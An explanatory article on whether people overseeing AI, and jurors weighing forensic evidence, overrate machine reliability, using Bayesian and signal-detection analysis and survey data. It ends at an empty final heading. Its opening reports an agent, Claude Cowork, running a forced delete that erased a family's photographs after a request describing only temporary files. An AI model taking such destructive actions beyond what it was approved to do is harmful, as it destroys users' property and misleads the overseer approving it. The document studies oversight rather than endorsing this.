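# Lay beliefs in machine infallibility and human oversight of AI outputs

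## What human oversight of AI is and what it means to think a machine infallible

Human oversight of AI means making a person responsible for checking, approving or correcting what an AI system produces or does. The overseer often has no training in how the system works, and sometimes none in the task either. Researchers have long asked whether overseers believe machines are nearly free of error, and whether that belief leads them to let errors through. The longest record of research on this question comes from criminal justice, where jurors and detectives must decide how to weigh DNA profiles, fingerprints and face recognition.

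In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted 15 years of family photographs after the person overseeing it approved a request to delete temporary files. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area, had asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. An AI agent carries out tasks in many steps using tools, in this case commands that act on the user's files. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, Cowork asked to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. The folder of photographs then disappeared, and it was not in the trash because the deletion had run through the command line. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* recounts that Davidov recovered the pictures through an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days. The story rests on Davidov's own posts, and the AI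 Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists it as an allegation.

On this account, Davidov saw a request about a harmless-sounding class of file and could not see the faulty step. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's later explanation that its script had run a forced-delete command on what it "thought was a separate empty folder". The request about temporary Office files did not reveal that assumption, and testing it would have meant reading shell commands or opening folders on someone else's computer. Davidov had experience with AI agents, as his fund had already replaced analysts with them. The current version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that users must select "Allow" before the agent permanently deletes files, should not expect to validate every individual command, and remain responsible for everything the agent does.

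### What overseers do, and why institutions want them

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. To intervene well, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Davidov could have refused the request, but he had very little to indicate that he should.

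Human oversight of AI takes several forms. Some people review outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. Others approve actions, as when a user clicks "Allow" on a permission prompt, which an agent shows before it takes an action. Others watch an agent as it runs and stop it if it goes wrong, and this kind of supervision is becoming more common. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work for long stretches and step in when they see a need. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and since August 2026 the company has been making an automated check the default in place of approval for each action. Without prompts, users have to decide for themselves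 when to check the agent's work, so their opinion of its reliability matters more.

Gaube and colleagues also describe slower layers of oversight beyond the person at the screen, in which developers watch for a decline in performance over many cases and compliance officers enforce rules. These people work with aggregate data and can estimate an error rate, while the person at the screen sees one output at a time and may never learn how often the outputs are wrong.

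Institutions want human overseers because technical safeguards leave some risk. For this reason, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those in hiring, law enforcement and health care. Institutions also want people to accept AI decisions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that people do so more readily when a human takes part, partly because they assume that somebody can explain the decision, change it or answer for it. But a doctor's approval may raise patients' trust even in a diagnosis that the doctor had no means of checking. Gaube and colleagues think oversight fails worst when the overseer carries the responsibility without the power to prevent harm and everyone else believes that a human is in control.

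### Belief, behaviour and well-founded trust

Infallibility belief is the belief that a machine or technical method almost never errs. A person can hold it without saying so, and may even admit that every computer makes mistakes while accepting the result on the screen without question. It therefore helps to distinguish stated trust (what people say about a machine's reliability) from behavioural trust (how far their decisions follow its output).

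Trust in a machine is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is, so high trust can be justified. Believing that a machine is right 99 times in 100 is accurate if the true figure is 99, but a serious error if it is 80. In-Mind describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If their mistakes are independent, then in 100 cases a doctor would be right on 8 of the tool's 10 errors, but wrong on 18 of the 90 cases the tool got right. Overriding the tool at every disagreement would therefore correct 8 diagnoses and spoil 18. Unless something in the case shows whether the tool is wrong, the doctor does better to defer. Ten patients would still get a wrong diagnosis, even though the doctor held no false belief about the tool.

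Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong output, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, cite evidence of both from older automation in aviation and monitoring work. They also find evidence of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They give two possible causes. People may overlook cues that signal an error, or they may think the system's judgement is better than their own. Only the second is related to belief in infallibility, and it is a weaker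 belief, since a machine can be better than its user and still err often.

Overreliance means accepting a machine output that is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that it is an action, not a feeling or an attitude. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole in it has overrelied, whatever the programmer thinks of the tool. Trust shapes the intention to rely, but so does the wish to save time and reduce workload, so a count of accepted errors is limited evidence of how much people trust the machine. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and found that overreliance made up a sustained share of incidents over the past decade. Their label covers any case in which people relied on a system without adequate verification, whether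 they trusted it too much or were in a hurry.

### The machine heuristic and the perfect automation schema

Two ideas from psychology describe where a belief in machine accuracy might come from. The first is the machine heuristic, which the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008. It is a rule of thumb for quick judgements, which holds that machines are more objective and accurate than people. Sundar used it in *The MAIN Model* to explain an earlier experiment in which participants read identical online news stories with different labels for who had selected them. They rated the stories as better when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. Sundar wrote that this was "probably" because people assume a machine's choice is free from ideological bias. The caution was sensible, since participants most favoured stories they thought other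 users had chosen.

Later studies tested the machine heuristic more directly. Sundar and Kim, in *Machine Heuristic* (2019), had 160 people make airline reservations and found them more willing to reveal credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Yang and Sundar, in *Machine heuristic* (2024), built a seven-item scale for the heuristic using three surveys with a total of 1,129 respondents. The surveys produced labels for machines that included "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous". A person who applies the heuristic rates machines above people without assuming any particular error rate, and so can still expect machines to make plenty of mistakes.

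The perfect automation schema is closer to a belief in infallibility. It pairs the expectation that automation works flawlessly with a sharp loss of trust when it errs. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe, 2002) introduced the schema to explain a conflict between people's stated views and their behaviour. In three experiments, nearly 275 students did a visual detection task with advice from automated or human aids. Their questionnaire answers favoured the automated aids, but in the task they were more likely to disregard the automated aids than the human ones, and they tended to rely on themselves. The paper proposed that people expect perfection from a machine and so give its errors too much weight. Belief in flawless machines thus entered this literature as an explanation of why people use machines too little.

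The schema predicts too much trust before the first visible error and too little after it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes a study in which a pilot thought that a single mistake by an automatic ground-collision avoidance system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The measured evidence is more mixed. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* split the schema into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, and found that the two correlated only weakly. All-or-none thinking was measured with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) add in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that only all-or-none thinking predicted the fall in trust after an error, so high expectations can apparently survive a mistake. Rieger,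 Kugler and colleagues, who study trust with a simulated X-ray task, note that more recent research has contradicted the schema altogether.

Even if the schema is right, trust collapses only when the person notices an error. Davidov discovered during the day's work that something had gone wrong, and warned others against the product. If nobody noticed an agent's mistakes, its overseer would keep their high expectations indefinitely.

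### Three explanations of a missed error

One explanation is that overseers miss errors because they think there are almost none to find. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* supports the premise, claiming that people who have not yet seen a system at work commonly assume it is perfect. Its example is the early users of ChatGPT who trusted citations that the system had invented. But those users also stood to save a good deal of work by not checking, which weakens the example.

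On a rival account, people are sceptical of machines, or at least give their output less weight than it deserves. Decision makers often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, and Dzindolet's students disregarded automated advice they claimed to prefer. If people usually underweight machine output, many of the errors that survive oversight are ones overseers introduce by overruling correct outputs or ignoring true alarms. Telling such people that machines make mistakes would do harm, because they already trust the output too little.

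On the third account, the causes are attention, effort and incentives. Merritt and colleagues review experiments on complacency, the failure to monitor automation adequately, and conclude that it is mainly a shift of attention to the operator's other tasks. In one of these experiments, operators with several tasks at once were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable, but reliability made no difference when they had a single task. In their own survey of 475 people, Merritt and colleagues found that attitudes to monitoring predicted how often respondents said they would check a system under heavy workload, even after accounting for trust in machines and the perfect automation schema. The hypothetical scenarios weaken this result, but it still counts against belief as the main cause. Engineers have reached a similar view from practice. Anthropic's *How we built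 Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click through many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, offer a way to keep these accounts apart. Operators can misjudge how useful the machine or their own effort would be, which covers inflated belief and excessive scepticism alike. They can fail to notice that they have a choice at all, as a person clicking by reflex might. Or they can knowingly take the worse option. The explanations also lead to different observations:

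| Explanation | What people say about the machine's error rate | Where mistakes concentrate | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated belief | Close to zero, and below the true rate | Among those who give the lowest rates, even when they have time to check | Learning the true error rate |
| Scepticism or underweighting | At or above the true rate | In correct outputs rejected and true alarms ignored | Evidence that the machine is reliable |
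| Attention, effort and incentives | Anything; the answer predicts little | In long sessions, under heavy workload, where correction is laborious | More time, cheaper checks, a stake in the result |

Real data seldom fit just one explanation. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, which fits the third explanation. They also corrected fewer when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI, which fits the first, although people can like AI without thinking it infallible.

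Davidov's click is just as ambiguous. He may have thought the agent incapable of such a blunder, or he may have had more important work than inspecting temporary files. It is also possible that neither mattered, because the prompt contained nothing that would have revealed the error. A study that attributes a missed error to belief has to show first that the overseer could have found it.

### Why jurors and investigators are a useful comparison

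A juror cannot rerun a DNA test, and a detective who receives a candidate match from a face recognition system cannot retrace how the software found it. Like Davidov, they have to judge a technical result by what they are told about its reliability and what else they know about the case. They also bring beliefs from elsewhere, and a much-disputed theory called the CSI effect holds that crime television is one source. Researchers can have mock jurors read or watch a simulated trial and reach a verdict, varying the test's stated error rate to see whether the verdicts change.

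Jurors are an imperfect comparison for the overseer of an AI agent because hearing the evidence is their only task and a lawyer is there to challenge it. Studying them is therefore a fairly good way to test belief in a machine's reliability, but a poor way to test attention. Investigators are closer to the overseer, since they have other cases waiting and can choose whether to look for more evidence. If people who have time, a warning and no other task still treat a reported match as conclusive, that would be much stronger evidence of inflated belief in the machine's reliability than any study of tired programmers could provide. If they discount the match, overseers more likely miss errors because of their working conditions.

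## How a believed error rate should change a decision

Whether jurors give a reported match too much weight depends on how much weight it deserves. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the answer:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. In a DNA case, the evidence is a laboratory's report that the suspect's profile matches the crime scene sample. The hypotheses are that the suspect left the sample and that somebody else did.

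### What a reported match is worth

If the suspect did leave the sample, a competent laboratory with enough material will almost certainly report a match, so the probability of the report is close to 1. If somebody else left it, a match can still come about in two ways. The suspect may share the true source's profile by coincidence, and the chance of that is the random match probability (RMP). Or the profiles differ, which has probability 1 − RMP, and the laboratory reports a match anyway because someone switched two tubes, contaminated a sample or misread the result. The chance of such a false report is the false positive probability (FPP). Adding the two routes together gives the probability of the report if the suspect is not the source, and so:

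likelihood ratio = 1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

Suppose the police find a suspect by searching a large database and have almost nothing else against him, so the odds that he is the right man are 1 to 1,000 before the match. One person in a billion has the profile, and the laboratory falsely reports a match one time in a thousand. The probability of a reported match if he is the wrong man is 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999999, or about 0.001, which makes the likelihood ratio about 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds by 1,000 gives even odds, so the suspect is as likely as not to be the wrong man, even though only one person in a billion has the profile.

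A juror who takes the false positive probability (FPP) to be zero gets a likelihood ratio of a billion from the same report, and odds of a million to one. Blackstone's maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If identity is the only issue, jurors who follow the maxim should convict only at odds of ten to one or more. This juror would therefore convict, while one who allows for laboratory error would acquit.

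The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false positive probability (FPP), however rare the DNA profile is. With an FPP of one in a thousand, moving from a one-in-a-million profile to a one-in-a-billion profile raises the ratio only from 999 to 1,000. In the early years of DNA evidence, American juries typically heard the probability of a coincidental match but rarely heard the probability of a laboratory error, so they had to estimate the laboratory error rate themselves, even though it was the more important number.

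How much harm a false belief does depends on the other evidence. The table gives the odds after a match on a one-in-a-billion profile.

| Odds before the match | FPP of zero | FPP of 1 in 10,000 | FPP of 1 in 1,000 | FPP of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 billion to 1 | 20,000 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 100 million to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 million to 1 | 10 to 1 | Even | 1 to 10 |

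When the other evidence against a defendant is strong, a juror who thinks the laboratory is infallible reaches the same verdict as one who knows its error rate. The belief is dangerous when the match is almost the only evidence. The verdict should also depend on the chance of a false match in the particular case, which may be lower or higher than the laboratory's overall error rate. Two independent tests that each err one time in 100 would both err one time in 10,000, but a repeat test offers no protection against contamination that occurred before the laboratory divided the sample.

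People can also overrate a match even when they know the error rate. A juror who is told that the false positive probability (FPP) is 1 in 100 may conclude that the match is 99% certain to be right. But if investigators tested 1,001 people, one of whom had left the sample, they would expect one true match and about ten false ones, so any given match would have about a 1 in 11 chance of being right. Forensic statisticians call the juror's mistake the false positive fallacy. It produces the same overconfidence as believing that the test is infallible, so if jurors in a mock-jury experiment give a match too much weight, that result alone doesn't establish the cause.

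### When an output is worth inspecting

A juror has to weigh a result, whereas an overseer often has to decide whether to look at it at all. Inspection pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the believed chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that inspection finds the error, L is the loss if the error passes, and c is the cost of inspecting. Suppose that a missed error costs 5,000 dollars, an inspection costs 10 dollars' worth of time, and inspection finds half of the errors. An overseer who believes that 2% of outputs are wrong expects an inspection to save 0.02 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 50 dollars, and should inspect. An overseer who believes that 0.1% are wrong expects to save 2.50 dollars, and should not. The switch comes at 0.4%, or one error in 250 outputs. Nothing about the work, the stakes or the overseer's skill has to change for checking to stop.

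If the true error rate is 2%, the mistaken belief costs about 40,000 dollars per 1,000 outputs. Without inspection, the 20 or so errors cost 100,000 dollars. Inspecting every output costs 10,000 dollars and still lets through ten errors, which cost 50,000, for a total of 60,000.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a fuller version of the rule by modelling a worker who can do a task, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. In their model, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task and may fail. L should therefore be the amount the overseer expects to save by catching an error, after subtracting the cost of correcting it. The rule also applies to choosing between a quick check and a careful one. According to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a better check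 is worthwhile if its added cost is no more than the loss times the chance of error times the gain in detection. In the example, raising d from 0.5 to 0.8 would be worth 30 dollars per output to the overseer who believes the error rate is 2%, and 1.50 dollars to the one who believes it is 0.1%.

Checking can also vary in thoroughness. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats it as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. In the paper's main example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while a missed error results in ten hours of lost time. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Where the true rate is above roughly 8.5%, a worker who believes it is a tenth of that rate saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes because more errors are missed. A worker who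 believes the rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about seven minutes. Under these assumptions, it is much better to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it.

Lijo tested the effect of belief alone, using an AI reviewer rather than people. The reviewer checked short briefs of company figures, and he had planted a wrong number in 30% of them. When he told it the true error rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and let no wrong figure through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out wrong. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed it, so the false rate led to errors by reducing how much it checked. The prompt had given the reviewer the costs of checking and of errors, which made checking worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%, so the experiment mostly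 demonstrates that arithmetic. It doesn't show whether people respond as sharply to a believed error rate.

### Why an unchecked output does not reveal a false belief

If the true error rate in the example is 0.1%, inspecting 1,000 outputs costs 10,000 dollars and prevents half an error on average, which saves only 2,500 dollars, so the overseer is right never to inspect. About one error in every thousand outputs will still get through, and anyone who investigates it will find that the overseer approved a faulty output without reading it. This is overreliance by the definition used here, and it looks just like overreliance caused by blind faith, even though the overseer's belief about the error rate was accurate.

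Cases where a check is not worth making need not be rare. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 constructed problems about when to test a fallible partner, and skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. In some of these, no test result could have changed the decision. In others, the information was useful but cost more than it was worth. Six of the seven models bought one such test, which cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by 0.046.

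The other terms in the rule can stop an overseer from checking even when p is correct. Suppose the overseer knows the error rate is 2%, but the employer or a customer bears most of the loss, so a missed error costs the overseer 500 dollars instead of 5,000. An inspection then saves the overseer 5 dollars and costs 10. Huang and colleagues build their model around this gap, and in their main illustration a failure costs the institution twice as much as it costs the worker. Workers who are poor at spotting errors may rationally stop checking, and the institution can end up with worse results than before it introduced AI. A small difference in skill can lead one worker to check and another to approve everything, even if neither is biased. In Davidov's case d may have been close to zero, and then no belief about Claude Cowork's error rate would have made a closer reading of the prompt worthwhile.

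For the same reason, the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code is weak evidence of what users believe. They may be approving requests that deserve approval. Lijo finds a similar ambiguity in an experiment with management consultants, on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for those without GPT-4. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged its reliability correctly and seen little reason to spend time checking in an experiment where a wrong answer had little consequence for them. Varying the stakes, or telling the consultants the model's error rate on the task, could have distinguished these explanations.

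The rule still requires evidence for a low estimate of p. After 20 outputs without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lijo calculates that the number of clean audits a user needs before they stop checking is about three divided by the break-even rate. At a break-even rate of 0.4%, that is 750 audits, or about 1,500 if each inspection finds only half of the errors. Few overseers will have examined that many outputs of one kind, so a decision to stop checking usually depends on a belief that didn't come from their own audits.

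### Telling errors apart and being ready to reject them

After looking at an output, the overseer still has to accept or reject it. Gaube and colleagues treat this part of oversight as signal detection, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong and must tell them from harmless variation. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, how well a person tells right cases from wrong ones, from the response criterion, how ready the person is to answer one way. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions that the two kinds of case make. When d′ is zero, the person cannot tell them apart.

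Researchers estimate an AI overseer's suspicion and discrimination from the rates of hits and false alarms. A hit is rejecting a flawed output, and a false alarm is rejecting a sound one. More suspicion raises both rates, while better discrimination raises the hit rate without raising the false alarm rate.

An experiment on face matching shows the difference. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some saw only the photographs, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from a computer or from a human reviewer. The table pools the two sources because they had nearly identical effects. A hit means answering "same" when the photographs show one person, and a false alarm means answering "same" when they show two people. A higher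 criterion means that volunteers were more reluctant to answer "same".

| Label on the pair | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The label "same person" produced more hits and more false alarms than "different people" did. The criterion clearly shifted between the two labels, while the differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error. Volunteers could apparently tell the faces apart about as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair a match when it was already labelled as one. Accuracy stayed between 73% and 75% throughout, so it would not have revealed the change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI assistance because equal accuracy can hide a shifted threshold.

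A label can move only the criterion because it is evidence about whether the photographs show one person. It changes the odds before the volunteer compares the photographs, but it does not change the photographs themselves. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best user of an imperfect classifier keeps two criteria, one for each answer the classifier can give. Howard's labels were worthless, because each pair was labelled "same" for half of the labelled group and "different" for the other half, but the volunteers could not have known this. Following a label is a mistake only if the criterion moves further than the machine's accuracy warrants. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that a general readiness to accept advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when the AI is less accurate.

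Belief in infallibility should affect the criterion in the same way. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best criterion depends on how often errors occur and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that rejecting a sound output wastes 100 dollars and passing a flawed one costs 5,000. The overseer should then reject whenever the odds of an error are better than 1 to 50. Someone who believes that 2% of outputs are wrong starts at odds of 1 to 49, so the slightest suspicious sign is enough to justify rejection. Someone who believes that 0.1% are wrong starts at 1 to 999 and should reject only if they see a sign at least about 20 times as common in flawed outputs as in sound ones. A sign ten times as common would lead the first person to reject the output and the second to pass it, although both noticed it. Someone who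 believes the chance of error is exactly zero should pass the output whatever they see.

The criterion can also move towards suspicion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. They varied how much detail the reviewers saw about the steps taken to verify each recommendation. The reviewers, which could always see the evidence, caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But the most susceptible model's rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the detail increased, a problem that counting only the errors caught would have missed. Two models hardly changed.

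Inattention should mostly lower sensitivity, because a person who barely looks cannot tell good outputs from bad. A lenient criterion is harder to interpret, because it can come from a small personal stake as well as from a belief that errors are rare. In the example above, an overseer who correctly believes the error rate is 2% but bears only 500 dollars of the loss should wait for a sign that is about ten times as common in flawed outputs as in good ones. That overseer will pass many of the same errors as a colleague who thinks the machine is almost perfect. To attribute the leniency to belief, researchers have to ask people what error rate they expect, or set one for them and see whether their decisions change with it.

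## Surveys of how often people think forensic tools and AI go wrong

Researchers in several countries have asked people how often they expect forensic science to go wrong, and the answers for DNA analysis alone differ by a factor of about a million. Some surveys suggest that potential jurors think DNA analysis is almost infallible, while others suggest that they expect it to fail often.

### Surveys that find near-infallibility

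In *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, Koehler (2018) describes giving three false statements to a random sample of 322 Americans eligible for jury service. The first was that a century of scientific tests has repeatedly shown that everyone has a unique set of fingerprints. The second was that, according to recent studies, a competent, well-trained examiner has less than a one in a million chance of declaring a match between DNA samples from two different people. The third was that tests from the past few decades provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that American courts have admitted. More than four in five people accepted each statement, and 64% accepted all three.

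Only the second statement is about how often examiners go wrong, and it is easy to confuse with the true claim that many DNA profiles are rarer than one in a million. Someone who had heard that claim might agree with the statement without considering switched tubes or contamination. Someone who agreed with the third statement could believe that good studies exist and that they found many errors. Since none of the three statements was true, the 64% may also include people who tend to agree with anything that sounds authoritative.

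In a separate study by Koehler, potential jurors estimated the chance that an examiner would err in each of five forensic sciences. The median answers ranged from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. At the DNA rate, a laboratory that made 1,000 comparisons a year would make a mistake about once every 10,000 years.

Martire, Ballantyne and colleagues (2019), in *Forensic science evidence*, surveyed 674 jury-eligible people in three waves between 2011 and 2016. Respondents rated the reliability of forensic evidence and estimated how often examiners report a false positive. They considered the evidence highly reliable and appeared to underestimate false positives, at least compared with the best or most plausible figures available. Fifty-three forensic practitioners did the same, which suggests that a lack of technical knowledge is not the whole explanation.

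The 183 forensic analysts surveyed in *Perceptions and estimates of error rates in forensic science* also thought errors were rare, although their estimates varied widely and some were unrealistically low. Judges underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods too, according to the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence's *Insights*, but much less than lay people and lawyers do. In *Reasoning about Forensic Science Evidence*, Spellman and Quigley-McBride (2023) suggest that experience may not correct analysts' beliefs because analysts almost never find out whether they were right in a real case, and may take a conviction as confirmation even though their own report helped bring it about.

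### Surveys that find doubt

Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2019), in *Beliefs about error rates and human judgment in forensic science*, expected similar faith in Australia. They wrongly predicted both that people would put the chance of error below 5% at each stage of a forensic investigation and that they would put the accuracy of each technique above 90%.

The 101 participants, whose average age was 55, imagined a crime for which police had charged a suspect. For each of six stages, from collecting the evidence to presenting it in court, they answered the question "how likely is it that an error could occur during this process?" Average answers ranged from 39% for testing to 45% for analysis. Participants then gave their overall impression of the accuracy of 16 types of evidence. They rated document analysis lowest at 65%, compared with 71% for voice analysis, 74% for the analysis of faces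 in security footage, 88% for fingerprints and 90% for DNA. None of these estimates was related to how much crime television participants watched.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked how much human judgement each stage and technique involved. At every stage, people who saw more human judgement expected more error, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.50. DNA analysis was the only technique rated clearly below the midpoint for human judgement, and it was rated the most accurate, as the machine heuristic would lead us to expect. But across participants' ratings of a single technique, human judgement and accuracy were negatively correlated for only 5 of the 16 techniques, and even the strongest correlation, for fingerprints, was a modest −0.32.

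Americans were even more doubtful. *Public beliefs about the accuracy and importance of forensic evidence* (Kaplan, Ling and Cuellar, 2020) reported average accuracy estimates from 55% for voice analysis to 83% for DNA, with most of the ten techniques between 65% and 75%. Respondents thought that an error could occur about half the time at each stage. The agreement with the Australian results is less impressive than it looks, because this survey used a modified version of the same questionnaire.

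Kaplan-Damary, Jonathan-Zamir and colleagues (2024), in *Forensic Science*, found that the same people expressed both trust in forensics and doubts about it. They surveyed 1,342 Jewish adults in Israel online in September 2022, using five-point scales. In response to general questions, about 47% agreed that forensics always identifies the guilty person, twice as many as disagreed, and 64% agreed that science is the most reliable way to identify perpetrators. When then asked about the stages of the forensic process, between 35% and 46% saw substantial error at each stage, while only 15% to 28% saw little or none. But when asked about particular kinds of evidence, respondents rated all five forensic techniques as less error-prone than alibis, confessions and eyewitness testimony.

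Kaplan-Damary and colleagues suggest that asking people about the stages of DNA analysis makes them picture how errors happen, while asking about DNA analysis as a whole lets them answer from a general impression. If they are right, most people have not settled on an error rate before a researcher asks for one.

### Why the answers clash

| Survey | What people rated | How they answered | Answer for DNA |
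|---|---|---|---|
| Koehler | Chance that an examiner errs | Choice from a list | 1 in 10 million (median) |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Accuracy of the type of evidence | Slider from 0% to 100%, starting at 50% | 90% accurate (mean) |
| Kaplan, Ling and Cuellar | Accuracy of the technique | Percentage | 83% accurate |
| Kaplan-Damary and colleagues | How prone to error the evidence is | Five-point scale | Least error-prone of eight types |

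An error rate of 1 in 10 million and an accuracy of 90% cannot both be literal beliefs about the same event, and the difference would decide many cases. For example, the odds that the suspect from the database search was the source were 1 to 1,000 before the match. After the match, those odds should be about 10,000 to 1 for a juror who put the false positive probability (FPP) at 1 in 10 million, but only about 1 to 100 for a juror who put it at 1 in 10.

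The answer format is a more likely explanation for the gap than nationality, since Koehler's figures and those of Kaplan, Ling and Cuellar both describe Americans. In Double Loop Podcast's *Episode 161* (2018), Glenn Langenburg and Eric Ray discuss Koehler's study and find his medians "suspiciously close to the center" of the answer options. People with no idea of the true rate may reasonably take the middle of the list as a hint, so a list centered around one in a million would lead them to answer near that figure.

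Ribeiro's slider had the opposite bias. It started at 50%, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the estimates. Participants would also have to drag the slider to nearly the same place to report an error rate of 1 in 100 as to report 1 in 10 million, because both lie within the last percentage point of the scale.

The averages add to the problem because Koehler reported medians, which ignore how extreme the highest answers are, while Ribeiro and colleagues reported means, which a minority of doubters can lower considerably. Their mean for DNA was 89.95%, with a standard deviation of 15.85 points. If 71 of 100 people had answered 100% and the other 29 had answered 65%, the mean and standard deviation would have been almost the same. The published mean is therefore compatible with a large majority believing that DNA analysis is perfect. Ribeiro and colleagues made their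 raw data public, so anyone can check the actual distribution.

People may also have been judging different things. Koehler asked about mistakes by examiners. A question about "accuracy" could cover missed matches, degraded samples and inconclusive tests, so a person might think that DNA analysis identifies the wrong man once in a million cases but fails to help in one case out of ten. The questions about stages were broader still because they asked whether an error *could* occur, which would include a mislabelled bag that the next technician corrects.

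If errors at the six stages were independent, the Australian participants' estimates for each stage would imply a 96% chance of at least one error in any investigation, yet they put the error rate for DNA at only 10%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people ignored their own earlier answers. Some probably did, but the answers may conflict less than they seem to, because most errors at a stage need not lead to a wrong result and the questions about stages concerned forensic science in general rather than DNA in particular.

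Researchers could test the response-scale explanation by giving randomly chosen groups the same question with different scales, but nobody appears to have done so for forensic error rates. The closest study is *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, in which examiners typed in a false positive rate for their industry with no list or slider to guide them. The median answer was 1%, and the range was 0.01% to 10%. That is far from both Koehler's medians and Ribeiro's averages, but examiners know more than jurors, and 36% of them gave no answer.

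Differences in wording and samples between surveys prevent firm conclusions about change over time, according to Springer's summary of a review of five such surveys by Jason Chin and Carlos Ibaviosa. The public rated DNA's reliability at 94% in a 2008 study and 83% in a later one, but this difference may not reflect a loss of trust.

Rankings of forensic techniques are more consistent across surveys than percentage estimates. Kaplan-Damary and colleagues compared five earlier surveys and found considerable agreement that DNA and fingerprints are the most reliable techniques, followed by bite marks and hair, with shoeprints well behind. The order of the top two is less certain. Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell's survey in *Forensics and Fallibility* found that jury-eligible adults placed great weight on fingerprints, even compared with DNA.

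### Estimates against measured error rates

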